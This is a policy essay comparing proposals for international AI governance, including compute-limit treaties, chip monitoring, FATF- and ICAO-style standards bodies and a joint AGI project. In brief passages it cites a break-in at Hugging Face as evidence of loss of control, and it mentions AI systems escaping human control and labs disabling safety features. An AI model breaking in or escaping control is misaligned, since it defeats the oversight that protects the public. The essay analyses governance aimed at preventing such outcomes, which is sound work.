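The upper limit is low enough that existing models exceed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

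A developer that wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the work in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list.

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Running at half their maximum speed in a common low-precision format, the chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do some unauthorized training, but passing the upper limit would be slow.

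### Chips, research and researchers

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster in their territory and place it under monitoring. They would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Companies could keep their data centres, but inspectors would be on site continuously to check what the chips were doing. If inspectors could not determine this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

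One way to check would be to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model currently requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a new frontier model. Inspectors could also measure a building's power use, or rerun a sample of its declared computing jobs and compare the results.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Concentrated production makes this easier, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues concede that China is building its own supply chain.

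The most unusual part of the treaty is its ban on research. Each year, better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model to about a third, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a little over four years of research would reduce a 10²⁴ training run to 10²², which sixteen chips could do in a week without anyone's permission. Progress can also come suddenly. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

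The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, by the proposal's estimate, so watching many of them might be feasible. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method in private, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to detect.

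Scher and colleagues accept much of the surveillance of scientists that the American consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid. They argue that unrestricted AI development would be a greater danger to liberty, because a handful of people might gain control of a superintelligence.

### Countries that refuse to join or decide to leave

Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the treaty calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

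The treaty's definitions broaden this power. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A country that had never signed could be legally presumed to be endangering humanity for training a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the Executive Council would judge that afterwards, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

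Scher and colleagues base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself if it suffers an armed attack. A training run does not obviously count as one. Their precedents include the 2025 strikes on Iran, after which inspectors had far less access. They argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable. That argument is reasonable for members, but countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to those terms.

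A member could leave after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, much as under the NPT. Unlike the NPT, the treaty would first require it to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face attack after leaving. These terms are meant to stop a country from building up its capacity as a member and then withdrawing, as North Korea did.

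A closely related draft gives the two leading powers much less control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same training limits and right to use force. But the agency's council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It would decide most questions by majority, so eight votes could send inspectors to the United States.

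The version by Scher and colleagues protects its two strongest members, the United States and China, much as the Security Council protects its five permanent members. The two countries would both have to approve any surprise inspection, so each could block one on its own territory. They could also amend the treaty for all members by agreeing between themselves. By Morgenthau's test, every member except these two would lose final authority over AI within its borders. Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues seem to have accepted the realist view that great powers will not join without a veto.

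### Belfield's agency for national rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds on American and European rules that, at the time, placed extra duties on developers of very large models. It proposes an International AI Agency to align such national rules and check that countries apply them. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology, for example by helping poorer countries get access to AI.

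The agency would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would first evaluate new ones and share what they learned. Governments would then agree common standards at their regular AI summits. Monitoring would follow, starting with checks that companies had published what they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model for wide-ranging inspections.

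Belfield proposes that governments look closely at training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban them. Developers could go ahead with these runs, though they might first have to show that their plans were acceptably safe.

The main sanction Belfield proposes is a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The agreement would affect very few products, since fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made are of this kind. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. It could then put considerable pressure on the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, but it would do little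 to reassure Americans about what China was building.

His plan requires much less than the treaty does, but it has still met obstacles in the United States. President Trump revoked the main American order on reporting large training runs in January 2025, and in September 2026 Lehane was still asking Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules. An agency that harmonizes national rules can do little about a leading country that has none.

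### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics had doubted the comparison with the IAEA from the start. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that a bomb needs particular materials, which leave traces that inspectors can find on a cotton swab, whereas AI is mostly software with thousands of ordinary uses. They also argue that governments created the IAEA because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale. They would prefer national regulators like those that approve medicines, and an international agency like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence for governments.

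Belfield replies that although a finished frontier model is not a physical object, making one takes a great deal of equipment and power. He cites a projection that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has at least six manufacturers. He expects tests of new models to provide the evidence of danger.

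Both sides are partly right because they describe different stages. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but once a developer has trained a model, anyone with a copy of the files can run it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their limit by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these publicly, and the treaty would not try to recall them, only forbid people from improving them with much more training. Unlike a country that has given up its plutonium, a company that has deleted a model may still have a copy on a few disks.

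The break-in at Hugging Face has weakened the objection about evidence. It makes loss of control harder to call purely hypothetical, though it falls well short of showing that AI could wipe out humanity.

As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given AI capability, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its limits and looking for smaller clusters. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect detection to become quite difficult. Their proposed treaty nevertheless sets the limit at 16 chips, so inspectors might never find illegal clusters across a wide range of sizes. Belfield accepts that his proposal would make much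 less sense if methods improved enough, or if developers learned to train large models across many small sites.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage likes the idea of an agency and thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear material. But he objects that inspectors cannot decide what to do about a country that breaks the rules. He wrote during the bombing of Iran, when hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings.

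Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see that Iran was enriching uranium, but not whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. An AI inspector might likewise know where the ten largest data centres were without noticing that a company had turned off a safety feature to speed up its automated research. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows.

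The treaty's own figures suggest that he is right to worry. At the per-chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a group of sixteen, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Passing the limit would not by itself produce a superintelligence, but a data centre could do it between monthly visits of the kind that suit a uranium store, so the treaty requires continuous monitoring. Destroying the chips would be safer, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their treaty therefore leaves the chips running under inspection, whereas the naval treaty of 1922 required countries to give up their surplus battleships.

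### Auditors inside the companies

Inspectors who can see what a chip is doing may also see commercial or military secrets. Engineers hope to build chips that can prove their use is within a limit without revealing anything else, but a government with physical control of a chip might be able to make it give false results. Scher and colleagues think chips that are secure enough could take two to five years to develop. Sceptics of a slowdown often conclude that a deal with China would have to wait.

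AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that people could carry out inspections now. Under "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would each place auditors inside the other's AI companies. The auditors could read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of how staff used the chips. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes. The auditors could also question employees and use AI to search the records. They could then enforce narrower rules than a limit on compute, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without people.

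The proposal's answer to concerns about secrecy is that there is little left to protect, because employees move between companies and publish research, and foreign spies can bribe them or hack their computers. This is a fair point about the present, but it may not persuade a government that hopes to improve security. An auditor with full access could collect secrets more systematically than spies, who get only some of them, and the leading country would have more to lose than other countries.

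AI Frontiers compares the auditors it proposes to the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases to count nuclear warheads. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but the records that show whether an AI company is obeying the rules also show how it makes its models. Military computers would be even harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, which are also where a government would probably hide a secret project. They acknowledge that other countries might find the lighter inspections unfair.

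Human auditors could still be very useful against the companies that now lead the field. Employees know what they are working on, and hundreds of them would have to keep quiet to hide a forbidden project. The argument is weaker against a government running a secret programme with a small, carefully chosen staff. To detect such a programme, AI Frontiers relies on counting chips at the factory and checking whether any are missing. A count of new chips would help, but inspectors would also need a reliable figure for those already sold or smuggled.

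### Support and acquiescence

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop developing AI, and they kept that statement in the version published in July 2026. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between the two governments and shared standards for securing chips. They expect support to grow once leaders understand the danger.

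Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, finds that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than research that is a few months ahead. The United States could therefore limit research and keep most of its lead. But keeping that lead might make a deal less attractive to Beijing. Japan's admirals resented being held to 60 per cent of American battleship strength, and a nine-to-one ratio would be much more lopsided. Scher and colleagues' AI treaty avoids some of this problem by applying the same training limits to everyone, but they admit that it would give up America's technological lead, which is a serious obstacle in Washington.

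If the US and China agreed, most other countries would probably join. Members could buy chips and use AI under supervision, while countries outside would have trouble doing either. Gruber gives a similar explanation for why Mexico joined its neighbours' trade agreement. The US and China would also need other countries to join, because Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, a US–China halt might last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

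Taiwan would be an awkward case, since China claims it and TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. The treaty would copy the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT. Russia would be harder to deal with. It has little AI compute, but it could shelter a forbidden project, and other countries are unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

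### Who could coerce the United States or China

The agency could not force either leading power, the United States or China, to do anything. Both could veto inspections and findings against themselves, and they would fund its whole budget. As with the veto in the Baruch Plan, this may not matter very much, because the treaty would let each of them act alone if it had credible evidence of cheating. In practice, then, each would have to punish the other's violations.

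The United States and China each have some means of punishing the other for breaking an agreement. The United States and its allies could withhold chips and chip-making equipment from China, though this would hurt less as China learned to make its own. China has less to withhold from American developers, who could continue with the much larger stock of chips they already had. Either country could sabotage the other's data centres, but a military attack would risk nuclear war. The most credible threat is probably to resume training, much as the threat of building new ships held the naval treaties together. But battleships were slow to build, while a country with 100,000 idle chips could resume training so quickly that its rival would have very little time to respond.

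Scher and colleagues mention a more radical solution but leave it out of their treaty. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's AI chips. This would come close to real coercive backing against a great power, without missile strikes. But each country would be giving its rival the power to shut down a large part of its economy, perhaps over a false accusation or during an unrelated crisis over Taiwan. Neither military seems likely to agree to that.

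Their deeper answer is that the two powers would need little coercion. They believe everyone would lose a race to superintelligence, including the country that finished first. In the repeated game, a country was tempted to cheat because cheating brought it 5 instead of 3. If successful cheating would instead destroy the cheater along with everyone else, both countries would hold back even without punishment. But both governments would have to keep believing this for decades. A president who thought American engineers could control a superintelligence but Chinese engineers could not would see a good reason to build one first, and no other country could safely force the United States to stop.

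## Standards bodies enforced through market access, and AI proposals modelled on them

An agency that could not safely use force against the United States or China might still affect what they can buy and sell. Several international bodies already work this way. They write standards and check whether national laws meet them, and banks, regulators and customs officers then impose financial costs on countries that fall short. Researchers and AI companies have proposed similar bodies for AI.

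### How the Financial Action Task Force works without a treaty

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, which no parliament had to ratify. The FATF began with 16 members and now has 40. According to Trager, about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

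The FATF's standards are forty recommendations to governments. For example, a country should make money laundering a crime, and its banks should find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Experts from other governments periodically study a country's laws, question its officials and publish a report, but the FATF does not inspect the banks. The experts grade the laws first and then the results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

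A country with serious failings that agrees to fix them goes on a grey list. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which in 2025 contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF tells its members to apply extra checks to dealings with blacklisted countries. Many banks also avoid grey-listed countries for fear of fines, although the FATF does not tell them to.

Morse (2019) calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. Investors cannot easily judge a country's laws, so they rely on the list. According to the UCLA International Institute's summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in the listed country then lose foreign business and press their own government for new laws. Thailand's history fits this account. The FATF moved Thailand to a harsher list in February 2012, the Thai parliament passed a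 law on terrorist financing a year later, and the FATF took the country off its lists in June 2013.

Morse found that listing led countries to improve their laws. It is less clear how much money listing costs them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. An earlier study by Matthew Collin and colleagues, which used bank messages, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) casts doubt on whether market pressure explains the FATF's influence.

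These findings could all be partly right, because governments may change their laws out of fear of losses that turn out to be small. Governments may also dislike being on the same list as Iran. That would be pressure through reputation, and it would make the FATF stronger evidence for the realists' critics than it first appears.

### Good laws that nobody applies

Passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. On companies that hide their owners, it found that about half of the countries had the necessary laws but only 9 per cent were getting good results.

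Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the same rules from the customer's side in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. The standards required these firms to ask for proof of identity, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for adequate documents. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules much more often than firms in the United States.

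The difference suggests that the FATF has more influence over small financial centres than over its strongest member. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on company ownership, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it, and could do so without any risk that banks would stop dealing in dollars.

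Russia is another hard case. The FATF suspended its membership in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia. Members decide by consensus and have not agreed to do so.

Poor countries are much more exposed. Their officials may have to write complicated financial rules that they have few people to enforce, and banks may leave anyway. In 2013 Barclays, worried about money laundering, tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families. Most of the people who stood to lose had done nothing wrong. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that fewer of the poorest countries would go through the process that leads to listing.

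### The bargain behind civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a treaty but relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. Its founders made it possible by leaving out routes and fares, the subject they disagreed about most. Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to plan for air travel after the war. The United States had most of the aircraft and wanted its airlines to fly wherever they liked. Britain feared American domination and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

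The Chicago conference never really settled the question of air routes, which countries still negotiate with one another. But according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the conference's technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The American delegate Fiorello La Guardia joked that "everybody is against bad weather". The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and did not join ICAO until 1970, but the system worked for other countries without it.

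ICAO audits governments but has no power to ground aircraft, as national governments do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its regulator fails. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same standards. After the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not start new US routes until the agency restored the rating more than two years later.

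This pressure had much less effect on Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian airlines kept hundreds of aircraft leased from foreign companies, and Russia put them on its own register. ICAO declared a significant safety concern, and its members voted Russia off its council that autumn. Russian airlines continued to fly the planes at home and on routes to friendly countries. Russia had already lost its flights to Europe and North America, so other countries had little more access to take away.

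Regroup Playbook suggests a similar division for AI, in which countries would agree on safety in a global body and argue about chips and export controls in smaller groups. But AI safety may be harder to separate from competition than aviation safety, where a rule about weather reports doesn't decide which country's airlines will dominate. A limit on AI systems doing AI research might well determine who leads in AI. If the global body left chips to other negotiations, it would also give up the best means of enforcing its rules.

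### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions to get countries to join. From 1990, its members could not import the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty. From 1993, they also could not export these chemicals to those countries, or import refrigerators, air conditioners and some other goods containing them. A country that did not join could still trade if it showed that it was complying with the treaty's rules.

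These limits stopped factories from moving to countries without rules and made membership more valuable as more countries joined. A country that exported refrigerators could ignore a treaty with a few small members, but not one that included most of its customers. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat to restrict trade was credible because carrying it out protected members' own industries. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

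Trade limits were not the only reason. The United States, the leading producer, supported the treaty from the start. American manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, and Trager and colleagues note that they probably supported the treaty partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. Richer members won over China and India, which could have undermined the treaty, by agreeing to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The two countries joined in 1991 and 1992.

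Members could also catch cheating by measuring the air, a method that does not depend on anyone's honesty but would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

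### Trager's plan to certify countries

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in 2023. Like the FATF, it would judge governments, not companies. National regulators would inspect their own AI developers, so the American government would not have to let foreigners see how its companies build models. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

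To win certification, a country might have to license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
- the companies that train them;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

The first threshold is the same one at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, but this scheme would let a developer go ahead if it met the safety standards. The scheme covers only civilian AI because its designers expected agreement on military systems to take much longer.

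Certified countries could refuse to import any product that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and to export advanced chips and other inputs there. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these trade limits into its own law before it could be certified. Agreements are normally weak because each member hopes that others will punish violators. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic unless governments acted to stop it.

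This is a clever answer to the problem that defeated the League, whose members each decided for themselves whether to apply sanctions. But Trager and colleagues admit that if a major market left, others might follow until little remained of the stronger agreement. Somebody would also have to withdraw certification from a member that failed to enforce the limits, and if that member were the United States, the others might choose to ignore the failure.

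Trager returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks a binding treaty between the United States and China on the speed of AI development is very unlikely for now. Governments could instead create a standards body by declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting, and he believes it could be working within months.

The proposed body's standards might forbid companies to release models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and might require outside experts to test models for safety. Members would then withhold technology from countries that did not meet the standards. The Netherlands could stop selling the lithography machines that print chips, South Korea could withhold memory, Germany could block exports of advanced optical equipment, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. Members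 could also deny these countries cloud computing and the most capable models.

Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. Nobody would need to visit California to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI accidents. But the FATF's experience suggests that a country can have the right law without getting the intended results. Trager would address part of this problem by collecting data from developers and from the companies that rent computing power to them.

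Cloud companies could play the part that banks play for the FATF. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that while money passes through banks, a developer with its own data centre needs no intermediary. Some of the largest AI developers, such as Google and Meta, own the computers on which they train their models. To oversee such developers, a regulator would have to rely on the companies themselves or send inspectors.

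Wagman (2026) chaired the risk group of the FATF, a standards body of this kind. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Developers would have to slow down or pause specified work when these signs appeared. She does not expect perfect verification, only a high enough chance of getting caught, and a large enough penalty, that cheating is not worth the risk.

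### Versions led by the United States

AI companies have proposed similar bodies, but usually with the United States in charge. In May 2026, as President Trump arrived in Beijing for talks, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global body that the United States led and China joined. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. This would be a modest start, since such institutes can share test results without punishing anyone.

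In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and, as an incentive, make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that he also wanted the forum to restrain the AI companies, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they obeyed.

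Altman's offer resembles Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, in which countries accepted inspection partly to get nuclear help. But the forum could most easily withhold technology from countries that import it, and it is much less clear from the proposal what would happen if the United States ignored a standard. After the US government shut off Anthropic's best model in June 2026, other governments also had reason to wonder whether following the rules would be enough to keep their access.

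On 21 September, at the start of that week's UN General Assembly, OpenAI again called for an American-led coalition on standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found, and which will write detailed criteria for outside assessors to use. Such criteria would be useful to any standards body, but they don't require companies to meet them.

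Other companies' leaders have paid more attention to domestic rules. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) compares their plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the FAA, with compulsory outside testing of large models and legal power to block their release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded body that would receive new models up to 30 days before release, with companies submitting them voluntarily at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that Hassabis based his proposal on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

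Amodei also backed a global standards body during the summer. In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Wagman reports that Amodei wants action first within companies, then between companies and governments, and finally globally, including China. A strong American regulator would help with the last step, because a country can hardly ask others to license their developers when it doesn't license its own.

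Görgen, who advises a Brazilian ministry, objects that these plans let the companies design their own regulators and leave most of the world outside. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* instead recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer to help write standards but change it substantially, and cites the FATF as an example of what the G7 can create. Even an enforceable G7 agreement would not include China.

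### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill would give governments control of the technology itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is tentative, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

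The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. A major decision, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders.

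Countries that did not join could remain "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade. Outsiders would get more than they would under most proposals, but they would have to trust a project in which they have almost no say.

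MacAskill also tries to restrain the strongest member. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut them down. Each founding country would also hold part of the finished model's encrypted files. Scher and colleagues considered similar switches between the United States and China but left them out of their proposal. Allies might accept them more readily, though the United States would still have to let the leader of a small country such as New Zealand shut down data centres on American soil.

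His model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and its share fell as other countries joined. The Soviet Union helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977. Intelsat shows that countries will accept American control of a useful service for a while, but communications satellites did not threaten to make one country permanently dominant.

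### What trading partners could do to Washington

Trager expects both China and the United States to join a standards body, especially if their trading partners do. The reasoning is much like that in Gruber's account of Mexico. Suppose a country earns 100 from selling AI abroad and would lose its sales to members if it stayed out. If meeting the standards costs it 20, joining pays once members make up more than a fifth of its foreign market. Each new member also increases the pressure on the countries still outside.

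But if the government believes that meeting the standards would let a rival overtake it, and puts the cost at 150, it will stay out even if every customer abroad belongs to the body. The argument therefore works well for rules about testing and reporting accidents, but badly for rules that would make a leading country give up its lead. It also works better on companies than on governments. Google and Microsoft changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers, but by 2025 Congress still had not passed a privacy law comparable to Europe's.

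*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to act with the European Union. These countries could open their combined markets only to companies that tested models before release and accepted independent audits. American companies would probably accept many conditions rather than lose so many customers. But they might still use a more dangerous model inside their own laboratories, which market restrictions would not prevent because the model would not be sold abroad.

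Countries that supply the chip industry can also apply pressure, because American companies need their products. MacAskill lists several threats they could make, including withholding lithography machines or selling them to China instead. He thinks such threats are very unlikely now but would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. Each supplier also has good reasons not to make them.

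| Supplier | What it could withhold | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | The machines need American parts |
| Germany | Optics for those machines | It relies on NATO for its defence |
| South Korea | Memory chips | American troops help to defend it |
| Japan | Materials for making chips | American troops help to defend it |
| Taiwan | The most advanced processors | It needs American weapons to deter China |

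So far the United States has used these dependencies more than its allies have. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American export rules drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the contest with China. In December 2025 Washington announced Pax Silica, a coalition to compete with China over AI supply chains. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven original signatories. The coalition's members include Japan and South Korea, whose governments would have to use a US-led coalition to put pressure on the United States.

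The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects less of middle powers, arguing that they cannot enforce a pause but can bring rivals together and draft standards that neither would propose to the other. That seems the more realistic role for now. It could still be valuable, because a government that changed its mind after a serious accident would have a text ready to sign.

### Whether exclusion would be enough against China

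China depends on foreign technology more than the United States does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs and published research, and some obtain American chips. On these figures, cutting off all such help would set China back about seven months. A standards body could not cut off all of it, because it would have no power over spies or published papers.

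Seven months could matter a great deal in a close race, but it would not keep China from building a dangerous model. A country blacklisted by the FATF has trouble moving money through London or New York even if it never changes its laws. But if China stayed outside an AI body and developed a system that escaped human control, the members' refusal to trade with China would not protect them.

The threat is also weaker because the United States already withholds many advanced chips from China, so Chinese developers, like Russia's airlines, have already lost some of what exclusion would take from them. Offering to lift existing controls might therefore persuade Beijing more than threatening new ones. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips in return for a 25 per cent fee (Babic and Wong 2026). Each such sale leaves the United States with less to offer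 later in exchange for China accepting safety rules.

Excluding China would also hurt the economies of the countries that did it. China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic goods, and it restricted their export in 2025. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* reports that several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, have earned more in China than at home. Members that depended on Chinese trade would be tempted to look for exceptions.

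Imports of Chinese AI would also be hard to stop. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company in Jakarta or São Paulo can copy a model without buying anything from China, and there is no shipment for customs officers to turn back. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, argues that open-weight models make control of compute less useful as a basis for governance.

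### Whether China would accept American leadership

China has joined bodies that the United States helped to create. It became a member of the FATF in 2007 and held its presidency in 2019–20. Membership gave Chinese banks better standing abroad, and because the FATF works by consensus, China has as much power to block a decision as any other member. It has a similar interest in aviation standards because its airlines want to fly worldwide.

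An American-led AI forum would offer China less. If Washington decided who received the technology, China would be accepting rules from its main rival in the field where the two compete hardest. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Beijing has spent several years presenting itself as a leader in AI governance, partly to help its companies abroad. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded their own AI organization.

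Trager and colleagues' version leaves more room for China. They suggest copying the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so that China and the United States would both have a seat without either being in charge. They also concede that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted safe flights and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but each wants to be ahead of the other in AI.

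A narrow agreement is more likely than a broad one. In May 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wants criminals to use AI for attacks, but he expected little more. Wagman would likewise concentrate on disasters that both governments want to prevent, and avoid arguments about privacy, censorship and military use.

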